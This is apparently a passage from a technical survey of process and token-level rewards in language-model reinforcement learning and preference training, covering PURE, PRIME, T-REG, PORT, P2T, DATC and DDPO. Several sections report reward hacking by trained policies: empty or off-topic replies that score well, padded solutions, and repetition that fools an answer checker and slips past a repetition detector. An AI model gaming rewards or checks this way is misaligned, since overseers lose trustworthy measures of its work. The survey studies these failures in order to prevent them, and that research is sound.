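The last row of the table shows an exploit that the minimum does not prevent. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, so it can outscore a real solution. After 270 updates, the policy trained only on PURE's process rewards began to produce such responses, including "Happy Birthday." and empty text. The process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone. They attribute it to the reward model's design, which scores each step from the text before it, so the score does not depend on whether a solution follows.

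The 49.3% comes from the best version saved during training, before the policy started writing such replies. Training doesn't use known answers, but choosing that version requires test problems that have them.

Using the minimum step score as the return has other weaknesses. If the reward model wrongly gives a low score to one correct step, the return of the whole solution falls, and longer solutions give it more chances to make this mistake. If it misjudges 5% of correct steps in this way, independently of each other, a flawless three-step solution has a 14% chance of at least one wrongly low score and a flawless ten-step solution has a 40% chance. The minimum also ignores how many other steps are wrong.

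Giving zero return to steps after the worst one can reverse the incentive when all the scores are positive. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.7. If the next step scores 0.8, its return is 0. If it scores 0.6, it becomes the worst step and its return is 0.6, so the weaker step gets more credit. When mistakes get negative scores, the better step gets more credit, so PURE depends on where the reward model places zero.

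The choice of baseline also affects whether models exploit process rewards. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward at each step, the policy learned to leave out the double line breaks that separate steps and wrote each solution as one long step. Rahman and colleagues saw the same collapse with a formula that also subtracted an average once per step. Cheng's team avoided it by calculating the baseline over tokens.

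Adding answer checks for a tenth of the training problems gave the most stable runs and raised the average from 49.3% to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one test, AMC 2023, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, or by nine problems out of 40. The average on the other four tests rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. Two other Qwen models also did better with the mixture, by 2 and 3 points. Training with the sum collapsed after 25 updates with or without the checks.

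Policies can also exploit answer checks. In a run with doubled process rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that contained the right answer, so the checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then gave zero reward to accepted responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed.

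### Why DeepSeek avoided neural process rewards

DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model mainly with rule-based rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, recounts the reasons given in DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project but dropped them, partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Its other reasons were that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and that retraining the reward model adds work. The company avoided neural reward models of any kind for large-scale reasoning training.

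*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a learned reward model for helpfulness learned to produce responses that the reward model rated highly but people would not have preferred, and that its performance on complex reasoning tasks suffered. The reward model scored whole responses, so this result supports DeepSeek's general distrust of learned rewards more than its specific objection to process rewards.

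DeepSeek's account is valuable because the company was training at a scale few academic groups can reach and had strong reason to want a denser reward. But the account explains a developer's decision and doesn't report a controlled comparison of process rewards with rule-based ones. DeepSeek's word "inevitably" is also stronger than the later evidence supports. Cheng and colleagues concluded the same about runs that relied only on process rewards, but they delayed the failure more than tenfold by changing the formula.

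*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) gives some independent support to DeepSeek's finding that steps are hard to define and judge. It describes splitting solutions at sentences, line breaks or explicit markers, and scoring the pieces with AI annotators, rule-based checks of intermediate values or measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these process rewards gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. A reward that made sense for linear algebra also differed greatly from one that made sense for logical inference. These attempts failed without any reported exploit, so preventing reward hacking would not have been enough to make them work.

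### PRIME and a reward model that keeps learning

PRIME keeps retraining its reward model during policy training, extra work that DeepSeek wanted to avoid. Each update uses the policy's latest solutions and checks of their final answers. If the policy starts producing empty planning steps because they score well, the checker marks those solutions as wrong, and the next update lowers their total reward. A frozen reward model would keep scoring them highly.

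In the available comparisons, PRIME's policy scored about the same as policies trained on answer checks alone. In Cheng's comparison, it averaged 48.9% on five tests, compared with 48.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with answer checks and 39.5% for the same model before that training. Rahman and colleagues report 43.6% for PRIME on six tests, using its developers' published figures, and 43.9% for their own training run with an answer key. The policies differed in training data and preparation, so differences of less than a percentage point mean little.

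These scores also do not isolate the effect of updating the reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME's advantages combine the process rewards with the answer checks. The answer checks could therefore account for most of the improvement. A fair test would repeat the run with the reward model frozen and everything else unchanged. Cheng's and Rahman's teams both recommend training the reward model alongside the policy as a remedy for the exploits they saw, but neither team tested it.

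Updating a reward model can correct a solution's total reward more easily than the way that reward is divided among steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies a mismatch in reward models that learn from labels on complete solutions but have to score unfinished ones during reinforcement learning. New labels on complete solutions do not remove this mismatch. More step labels may not help much either. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not further improve a reward model of this kind.

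The repetitive but correct responses from Cheng's run would pose a harder problem, because the answer check accepts them and a reward model that learned from the check would come to favour them. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME also needs each outcome to be either right or wrong. This requirement rules out much of the open-ended writing that preference optimisation is meant to improve. The paper's method learns step rewards from comparisons between two attempts at a task, much as DPO does, with the policy's previous version as the reference.

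### Evidence about causes and about frequency

Several of these runs give good evidence about causes because the researchers changed one part of the reward and the behaviour changed. Rahman's policies appended extra problems when the reward lacked the format rule, but trained normally with it. With the same reward model, Cheng's policies collapsed after 25 updates when process rewards were summed, and lasted about ten times as long when the minimum was used instead. The sample responses also show what the policy was doing, which is not clear from a falling accuracy curve alone.

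Even these comparisons can have more than one explanation. Replacing the sum with the minimum removes the reward for adding steps, but it also makes the rewards smaller, and large rewards can destabilise training by themselves. Rahman's step average, which never exceeds 1, helps to separate the two effects. The policy trained on it still padded its solutions, but more slowly and without a collapse. Small rewards may therefore prevent a sudden collapse without removing the incentive to pad.

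The published runs don't show how often process rewards fail in this way. The detailed cases all involve mathematics and Qwen policies with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Two of the three teams were introducing a remedy for reward hacking, which gave them a reason to show a baseline that fails badly. Developers whose process rewards worked without trouble have less to write about, and those whose runs failed may never publish them. Zhang's survey doesn't provide a rate either, because the 42 credit-assignment papers he examined in detail were not a random sample, and he recorded which difficulties each method was meant to address, not how many training runs went wrong.

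The length of a run also affects whether an exploit is recorded. Cheng's process-reward run would have looked like a success if it had stopped after 200 updates, but the exploit was evident by 300. Estimating how often exploits occur would require many runs across different models and tasks, all with the same length and definition of failure, both fixed in advance.

Cheng and colleagues could see the exploit at update 270 because they logged checks of the model's answers that were not used in training. On a task without an answer key, they would have seen only a rising process reward and could have missed the failure.

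## Trials of token-level rewards as regularisers and weights

The process rewards in the previous section failed when policies learned to collect them without solving the problem. A more cautious approach trains mainly on a preference or score for the whole response. It uses token-level rewards only to add a small term to the training objective or to set how strongly each update acts on each token. This reduces both the harm from wrong token-level rewards and the benefit from correct ones.

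### How T-REG obtains token rewards

T-REG (token-level reward regularisation) derives its token rewards from the reference policy itself through contrastive prompting, which compares a model's behaviour under two opposing instructions. Zhou and colleagues wrote two prompts, each containing the user's question and an existing answer. They ask the model for a better version of the answer in one prompt (more helpful, correct, coherent or concise) and a worse version in the other (unhelpful, incorrect, incoherent or verbose). In both, they ask it to stay close to the original.

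The model never writes either version. The researchers feed it the original answer as if it were the rewrite and record the probability of each token under each prompt. This takes only two passes through the model, however long the answer is. The token's reward is

$$\hat r_t = \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{better}}, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{worse}}, y_{<t})}\right) - 0.5$$

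Suppose a token has a probability of 0.30 under the "better" prompt and 0.10 under the "worse" prompt. The ratio is 3, so $\sigma(\log 3)$ is 0.75, and subtracting 0.5 gives a reward of 0.25. Swapping the two probabilities would give −0.25. Rewards always lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so one odd token can't dominate the update. But the reward depends only on the ratio, so probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 0.25, even though they are much weaker evidence.

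Because the original answer is in the prompt, the model can copy most of it under either instruction, and copied tokens get rewards near zero. Large rewards should appear mainly where the model would change something. In the answer about atmospheric gases, the "better" prompt should make "carbon" less likely if the model correctly identifies the third gas as argon. A model that identifies it as carbon dioxide may instead give the mistake a positive reward, since the "worse" prompt asks for errors. T-REG needs no annotator or extra model, so its token rewards contain no knowledge that the reference policy lacks. The wording of the prompts also adds a preference against verbosity.

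### How much the regulariser can change

T-REG multiplies each of these rewards by the log-ratio reward that DPO is learning for the same token, and training tries to make the sum of the products large. After dropping a constant, the regularisation term for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(x,y) = -\sum_{t} \beta\, \hat r_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Minimising it makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The full loss adds this term for both responses in a pair:

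$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(x,y_w) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_l) - r_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_w)\big)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is a response's summed log-ratio reward, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the regulariser and $w$ is the sequence weight, which is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. The weight starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's reward is 2 points higher than the rejected response's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 points lower. DPO's gradient contains the same factor, so the regulariser weakens on a pair as DPO's gradient for that pair shrinks.

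The shared factor makes it possible to add the two gradients token by token. DPO pushes the log-probability of every token in the preferred response up with strength $\beta w$, and every token in the rejected response down with the same strength. With T-REG, the strengths become

$$\beta w\,(1 + \alpha \hat r_t) \quad \text{in the preferred response}, \qquad -\beta w\,(1 - \alpha \hat r_t) \quad \text{in the rejected response}$$

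Zhou and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 for $\alpha$. Even at 0.5, the regulariser changes the push on a token by at most 25%, so it never reverses its direction. The token with a reward of 0.25 gets a push of 1.125 instead of 1 in a preferred response, and −0.875 instead of −1 in a rejected one.

This is a strong safeguard against wrong token rewards, but it also means that T-REG cannot correct a swapped preference label or stop training from making a correct word in a rejected response less likely. The label determines whether training raises or lowers each token's probability, and T-REG can at most shift the emphasis among tokens.

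### What T-REG improved

Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Before preference training, each model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the responses, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The trained models were tested on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has 500 harder queries on subjects such as coding, and it compares the model's responses with those of an older version of GPT-4.

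The table gives win rates in percent. "Corrected" and "plain" refer to AlpacaEval 2 with and without length correction. SePO has no Gemma scores because the Gemma policy trained with it produced degenerate text despite extensive tuning.

| Method | Llama, corrected | Llama, plain | Llama, Arena-Hard | Gemma, corrected | Gemma, plain | Gemma, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0 | 46.0 | 35.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 58.6 |
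| DPO with T-REG | 50.8 | 51.1 | 40.3 | 70.3 | 66.4 | 60.2 |
| SimPO | 52.5 | 47.1 | 33.1 | 73.5 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| SimPO with T-REG | 53.8 | 48.8 | 34.4 | 74.5 | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| SePO | 48.5 | 45.5 | 33.1 | – | – | – |
| RTO | 49.2 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 63.1 |

T-REG helped most when added to DPO on Llama, where it gained 3.8 points on corrected AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4 on Arena-Hard. The other gains on these two measures were between 1.0 and 1.6 points. Arena-Hard has 500 queries, so 1.6 points is eight queries, and the standard error of a win rate near 60% is about 2.2 points. Testing both policies on the same queries makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

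The paper's claim that T-REG consistently outperforms the baselines holds only on corrected AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and only against the same algorithm without T-REG. On the plain win rate, Gemma did slightly worse with T-REG under both algorithms. RTO, which trains directly on DPO's token rewards, scored 63.1 on Arena-Hard with Gemma, compared with 60.2 for DPO with T-REG. SimPO alone also beat DPO with T-REG on corrected AlpacaEval 2 for both models, so the choice of basic algorithm sometimes mattered more than the regulariser.

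Experiments on Llama that changed parts of T-REG suggest where its gain came from. Removing the sequence weight, so that the regulariser no longer faded, lowered the scores to 48.0 on corrected AlpacaEval 2 and 35.1 on Arena-Hard, close to plain DPO. Keeping the weight but taking the token rewards from a DPO model gave 49.8 and 36.9, which preserved most of the gain on AlpacaEval but lost most of it on Arena-Hard. Replacing T-REG with an ordinary imitation loss on every token of the preferred response gave 46.0 and 32.7, worse than DPO alone.

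A further control would be to shuffle each response's token rewards among its tokens. If training with the shuffled rewards worked as well, the benefit would not come from rewarding the right tokens. The only direct evidence about token accuracy is the three chosen examples from Chatbot Arena, so the experiment supports T-REG as a training method much better than the accuracy of its token rewards.

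### AI judges for methods trained on AI labels

ArmoRM, a reward model, ranked responses to choose the training pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. If both models rate some qualities more highly than people do, a method that fits ArmoRM's labels more closely will win more often without producing better answers.

The effect could be as large as the reported gains. Suppose that both models are biased towards bulleted lists, that a list raises a response's chance of being preferred by GPT-4 Turbo by 20 percentage points, and that people are indifferent to lists. A training method that increases the share of answers with lists from 40% to 60% would then gain 4 percentage points in win rate. Comparing it with another method trained on the same labels doesn't remove the problem, because the method that learns the labels better also learns more of their bias. The correction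 for length addresses only one such bias.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a GPT-4 Turbo response to the five candidates for each prompt and trained Gemma with WPO, a variant of DPO. The corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 76.7% without T-REG and 78.0% with it. The overlap was even closer here, because GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the baseline answers and judged the comparisons.

The gains may still be real, but checking them requires evidence that does not depend on a model's preferences, such as human choices between responses or, in mathematics, an answer key.

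### PORT and swapped preference labels

T-REG takes the preference labels as given. PORT, or preference optimisation via robust token-level reweighting, tries to limit the harm from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues give each token position a weight inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t} w_t\, \delta_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the log-ratio of the token at position $t$ in the response labelled as preferred, minus the log-ratio of the token at the same position in the other response. If one response is shorter, it is padded to the length of the other.

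The derivation starts from the gradient bias that swapped labels cause. Lower weights reduce this bias, but they also distort what the policy learns from correct labels. Zhu and colleagues find an upper limit for each of these two errors and choose the weights that minimise a combination of the limits. The solution is

$$w^*(z,t) \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\, \eta(z)\, \lVert \nabla \delta_t \rVert\big)$$

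where $\eta(z)$ is the probability that the pair's label is wrong, $\lVert \nabla \delta_t \rVert$ is the size of the gradient at position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two errors. Weights fall as the flip probability or the gradient rises. But the flip probability belongs to the pair, so it is the same at every position. Within a pair, the rule separates positions by gradient size and has no information about which words are mistaken.

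Nobody knows the flip probabilities, and computing a gradient for every position is expensive, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all the tokens in a training batch by their probability under the policy. If $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the shares of tokens that rank below the preferred and rejected tokens at position $t$, then

$$w_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})}, \qquad \gamma = 1.5,\quad \rho = 0.3$$

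If the rejected token outranks 90% of the batch and the preferred token outranks only 40%, the weight is 1.29. If the ranks are reversed, it is 1.74. The rationale is that a label is suspect if the policy assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the preferred one. Across 8,752 tokens, the rank difference had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it accounts for only about a fifth of that quantity's variation.

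The substitute also counts the policy's own mistakes as evidence against the label. If the policy assigns high probability to "carbon" where a correct label favours "argon", PORT weakens the correction. Position matching adds noise, because the 40th tokens of two separately written responses are usually unrelated.

A small experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows a benefit and a drawback of relying on the policy. They split 128 pairs by how clearly the initial policy already ranked the better response higher. A reward model's ranking matched the original label on 83% of the clear pairs and 59% of the unclear ones, so the policy's ranking contained information about the label's reliability. DPO's loss fell at a similar rate on both groups, but PORT's fell much faster on the clear pairs, which means PORT learned most readily from preferences that the policy already reflected.

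### Gaps between PORT's theory and its formula

The theory requires weights that average 1 and don't change when the label is swapped. PORT's formula meets neither condition. Swapping the label in the example above changes the weight from 1.29 to 1.74. Plain DPO effectively gives every token a weight of 1, whereas PORT's weights all lie between 1.11 and 2.02 with the chosen settings. PORT thus increases every token's weight, much as if DPO's $\beta$ had risen from 0.1 to 0.15.

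This change of scale may explain part of PORT's advantage. When Zhu and colleagues varied the settings on validation data, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1.5 more than tripled the margin between preferred and rejected responses, while varying $\rho$, which controls the differences between tokens, changed that margin by at most 17%. All the DPO-based methods in the comparison used a $\beta$ of 0.1, so running plain DPO at 0.15 would be a useful control.

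The guarantee that weighting reduces gradient bias also has conditions. If labels are flipped at random, it is enough for the flip rate to exceed the policy's average probability of misranking a pair. That probability is 50% before training, so the condition fails at first and can hold only later, when the policy separates most pairs well and DPO starts to memorise the flipped labels. If errors are concentrated on close pairs, the condition holds when the annotator is less certain than the policy.

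### PORT's results with added noise

For the main safety test, Zhu and colleagues trained on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH data, with added label errors. Each policy answered the same 100 prompts from another safety dataset, and a classifier counted the safe responses. The table compares PORT with plain DPO and with the best other method in each row. These other methods all filter pairs, weight them or adjust the DPO loss for a whole pair.

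| Added label errors | DPO | Best other method | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 45 | 54 | 56 |
| 30%, random | 42 | 53 | 55 |
| 40%, random | 38 | 48 | 53 |
| More frequent on close pairs, at the 40% setting | 38 | 44 | 49 |

PORT beat DPO by 11 to 15 responses. Its lead over the best alternative was two to five responses, which is small for a test with 100 prompts. The added errors didn't correlate with features such as length or topic, so the experiment doesn't test PORT against systematic bias.

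The classifier also counted irrelevant answers as safe. The PORT policy answered a question about pushing one's sister into a river with a long story about Mother's Day and a visit to a winery. Zhu and colleagues present this as a harmless response, but the example suggests that a policy can raise its safety score by ignoring the question.

On AlpacaFarm, a test of instruction-following, the researchers swapped 30% of the labels and had GPT-4 compare each policy's responses with those of the starting model. With LLaMA2-7B, PORT won an average of 67.6% of the time over three runs, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, which selects the pairs to train on in each batch. With Qwen3-4B, the figures were 53.6% for PORT, 46.3% for DPO and 53.8% for SamS. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers left out ties and inconsistent verdicts, which removes position bias but can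 make a lead look bigger. For example, if GPT-4 consistently preferred the new policy on 30 of 100 prompts and the old one on 20, and gave no clear verdict on the other 50, the reported win rate would be 60%.

These experiments compared PORT only with methods that work on whole pairs, so they can't show that the differences between token weights mattered. PORT's token weights also change the total weight of a pair. Replacing each token's weight with the average for its pair would test whether varying the weights between tokens helps.

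### Learned weights inside DPO

PORT's weights depend only on the policy's probabilities. Two methods from 2025, TIS-DPO and TGDPO, let learned token rewards set the weights. With a weight $u_t$ for each token of the preferred response and $v_t$ for each token of the rejected one, a loss of this kind has the general form

$$-\log \sigma\left(\sum_t \beta\, u_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \sum_t \beta\, v_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}\right)$$

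If all the weights are 1, this is DPO. As long as the weights are positive, the preference label determines which response training favours, and the learned rewards determine only which tokens receive the most emphasis. A wrong token reward can make training concentrate on an unimportant token, such as a comma, but it can't by itself turn a penalty into a reward, as it can in PPO with token-level rewards.

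TIS-DPO (token-level importance sampling for DPO) uses a statistical technique that weights data from one source to resemble data from another. According to Zhu and colleagues, it estimates the weights with an external reward model, which adds computation and may be inaccurate on text unlike its training data. TGDPO (token-level guidance for DPO) uses learned rewards for the same purpose. Errors in the model that supplies the rewards therefore affect both methods.

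An outside model also has an advantage that Zhu and colleagues don't mention. It may identify "argon" as correct when the policy does not, and so give extra weight to the correction that PORT would weaken. Their comparison did not include TIS-DPO or any other token-level method, so it doesn't show which effect matters more. T-REG did worse on Arena-Hard when its rewards came from a DPO model, which is indirect evidence that the source of the rewards matters.

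### P2T in mathematics

A reward model's gradients offer another way to find the tokens behind a score. P2T, or process-to-token attribution, starts from a process reward model's score for a solution step. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in that score when a padding token, which has almost no meaning within a solution, takes its place. Measuring this directly would require a new pass through the reward model for every token, so they approximate it:

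$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

Here $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ inside the reward model, $e_\varnothing$ is the list for the padding token, and the gradient $\nabla_{e_i} R$ measures how quickly the score $R$ changes with each number in $e_i$. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every token. The result estimates a token's influence on the reward model's score, which may differ from its effect on the chance of solving the problem.

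P2T then adjusts the step's score $R_s$ for each token according to the token's share of the total influence in the step:

$$r_i = R_s + 0.5\, R_s\, \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j} |I_j|}$$

If a wrong step scores −0.6 and its three tokens have 70%, 20% and 10% of the influence, their rewards are −0.81, −0.66 and −0.63. Keeping the step's score as a base limits the harm from a poor estimate, since no token's reward can differ from that score by more than half of it. All tokens in a step have rewards of the same sign, even if some of them raised the score and others lowered it. A version that used the sign of each token's influence did worse.

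The researchers added these rewards to the advantages that GRPO usually computes by checking final answers. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across seven mathematics tests. The Qwen3 results are for its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
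| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |

P2T also improved every score when tested on a model that reads both images and text. These results were scored against answer keys, so a judge's stylistic preferences can't explain them.

Part of the gain comes from the process reward model, which plain GRPO didn't have. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the step scores without dividing them among tokens raised the average from 48.0 to 50.6, and dividing them with P2T raised it to 53.8. The last two results come close to the comparison that He and colleagues' theory requires, because both versions use the same reward model and differ mainly in how finely they assign its scores.

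That last gain is surprisingly large, given how little the formula changes. In a step with 50 tokens, the average token has 2% of the influence, which alters its reward by 1%. Halving or doubling the strength of the adjustment changed the average score by no more than 0.6 points, but the choice of null token mattered much more. When Wu and colleagues replaced the padding token with the end-of-response token, the score dropped to 50.3, slightly below the version without any division. The choice of process reward model mattered about as much, with averages from 50.0 to 53.8. A few very influential tokens may account for most of the benefit, but variation between training runs could also contribute. Repeated runs, including some with shuffled token rewards, would help separate these explanations.

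P2T avoids one of the incentives that led earlier policies to pad their solutions. It adds a step's score only to the advantages of that step's own tokens, so a harmless extra step can't increase the credit of earlier steps. The extra step's tokens can still earn positive rewards, however, and the answer check is the main protection against solutions padded with such steps.

### DATC in preference training

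*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses reward-model gradients to set token weights in GRPO. The method, DATC, estimates whether GRPO's next update at each token would raise or lower the reward model's score.

Before choosing a token, a policy gives every candidate a number called a logit, which it converts into a probability. Let $g_t$ be the direction of change in the logits that would raise the reward model's score fastest, and $k_t$ the direction that would make the chosen token likelier. A token's credit is

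$$d_t = g_t \cdot k_t$$

which is positive if making the token likelier should improve the score. For example, suppose the policy gives "argon" and "carbon" a probability of 0.5 each, and the gradient predicts that "argon" would score 2 points higher. Before rescaling, the credit is 0.5 if the policy chose "argon" and −0.5 if it chose "carbon". If the policy had been 98% sure of "carbon", the credit for that mistake would be only about −0.002, because a small change in the logits barely affects such a confident choice. DATC may therefore give little emphasis to a policy's most confident mistakes.

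For a response with advantage $A$ and $T$ tokens, DATC chooses non-negative weights that average 1 and maximise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(A\, d_t\, w_t - \tau\, w_t \log w_t\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets measures the predicted improvement in the reward model's score. The second is a KL penalty for departing from GRPO's equal division of credit, and $\tau$ sets its strength. The usual KL penalty on the policy's distance from the reference policy remains in place as well. The best weights are

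$$w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A d_j/\tau}}$$

For three tokens with $A d_t$ values of 1, 0 and −1, and $\tau = 1$, the weights are 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. In the experiments, Hu and colleagues put the credits in each response on a common scale, then raised $\tau$ as much as needed to keep every weight between 0.25 and 4. Every weight is positive, so a correct word in a low-scoring response is still penalised, but the penalty can be as small as a quarter of GRPO's.

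The researchers trained four policies on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model scored the responses. GPT-4.1 judged the policies on AlpacaEval and a newer version of Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs for DATC.

| Policy | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
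| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

The gain for Qwen3-14B-Base is large, while the gains for Qwen3-14B-Instruct are smaller than the standard deviation across DATC runs. These AlpacaEval scores are not corrected for length, but by the end of training both Base policies wrote shorter responses with DATC than with GRPO. A judge's preference for long answers therefore doesn't easily explain the Base policies' gains.

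DATC's experiments include the shuffling control that would help to interpret T-REG and P2T. When Hu and colleagues moved each response's weights to random positions, Qwen3-14B-Base had a win rate of 32.6% on AlpacaEval, below both DATC and plain GRPO. The gain therefore depended on matching the weights to the right tokens. Capping the weights at 2 gave a win rate of 41.5% and capping them at 8 gave 46.0%, so DATC needs some tuning.

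P2T's success in mathematics didn't carry over to this setting. When Hu and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-14B-Base, P2T scored 36.4% on AlpacaEval and 29.7% on Arena-Hard, about the same as GRPO. Their reward model scored whole responses, whereas the original P2T experiments used one that scored solution steps. RED, which rewards changes in the score from one token to the next, reached only 13.2% and 22.3%. DATC has no results in mathematics.

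### Human judgements of the trained policies

Hu and colleagues also had seven people compare four of the Qwen3-14B-Base policies. The judges read anonymous responses to 120 new prompts and voted for the best response to each, with a second vote to break ties. DATC won on 78 prompts, GRPO on 20, P2T on 18 and RED on 4. GPT-4.1's verdicts on AlpacaEval put the four in the same order, so DATC's lead with this policy is unlikely to come from a bias shared by the reward model and the AI judge.

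The human test covered the policy with the largest gains in GPT-4.1's verdicts, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a difference between GRPO and DATC for Qwen3-14B-Instruct, where the measured gains were about one percentage point. The raters judged complete responses and never saw the token weights. Only four examples of those weights were published, though they look sensible. One shows an extra penalty on "Google" in an answer that named a search engine without enough evidence.

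## Trials of auditing, filtering and correcting AI labels

The regularisers and weights in the previous section change how strongly training acts on each token, but they don't correct swapped preference labels. Other methods correct the labels, discard doubtful ones or offset the average effect of errors. They all need information that the labels alone don't contain, such as human verdicts on a sample, a known error rate, a sign that a label is doubtful or a second opinion. That information determines which errors a method can catch.

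### Human verdicts on a sample

Suppose an AI annotator compares two language models, A and B, on 10,000 prompts and prefers A's response 70% of the time. People then judge 500 of these pairs, chosen at random. On those 500 pairs the annotator prefers A 72% of the time and people prefer A 64% of the time, so the annotator overstates A's share by about 8 points. Applying the same correction to the full set gives

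$$70\% - (72\% - 64\%) = 62\%$$

The result is lower than 64% because the 500 pairs happened to favour A slightly more than the full set does. The annotator preferred A in 72% of the 500 pairs and in 70% of the full set.

How much the AI labels help depends on how often they match human labels on individual pairs. If they differ on 20% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points, barely better than the 2.1 points from the 500 human labels alone. If they differ on only 8%, always in the same direction, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

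The correction fails if the audited pairs don't represent the full set. In another version of the example, half of the 10,000 prompts ask for essays, on which the annotator overstates A's share by 20 points, but people audit only short answers, on which it overstates A's share by 8. The average error is then 14 points and the true share is 56%, but the audit still gives 62%. Weighting can't fix this because the audit contains no essays. If essays made up 10% of the audit, researchers could count each essay five times and each short answer 0.56 times, although half of the estimate would then rest on 50 essays.

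### An audit inside the training loss

Xia and colleagues build this correction into DPO. Their method, debiased DPO (DDPO), uses $N$ pairs with AI labels and a smaller set of $n$ pairs with both AI and human labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i^{\mathrm{AI}} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\left(\ell_j^{\mathrm{AI}} - \ell_j^{\mathrm{human}}\right)$$

Here $\ell^{\mathrm{AI}}$ and $\ell^{\mathrm{human}}$ are the DPO losses on a pair under the AI label and the human label. The second sum, which the formula subtracts, estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss.

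The weight $w_j$ corrects for human-labelled responses that came from a different language model than the AI-labelled ones. It is the probability of the two responses under the model that wrote the AI-labelled set, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled set. For a random audit of the AI-labelled pairs, every weight is 1. Otherwise the weights can vary enormously, because small differences multiply across tokens. If each of 400 tokens is 1% more likely under the first model than under the second, the weight is about 54. The formula also assumes that both sets use the same kinds of prompt, so it would not fix the audit that left out essays.

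For DPO, the bracket is zero when the two labels agree. When they disagree, it equals the policy's margin $m_j$ in favour of the response that people preferred, so DDPO subtracts $w_j m_j/n$ from the loss for each disagreement. Since $n$ is smaller than $N$, a policy flexible enough to memorise the audited disagreements could lower this loss indefinitely by increasing their margins. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming bounded rewards, but developers would need to watch for it in long training runs.

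The researchers also prove an upper limit on how far the reward of DDPO's policy can fall below that of the best policy. If both sets of responses come from the same model, the limit is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}$$

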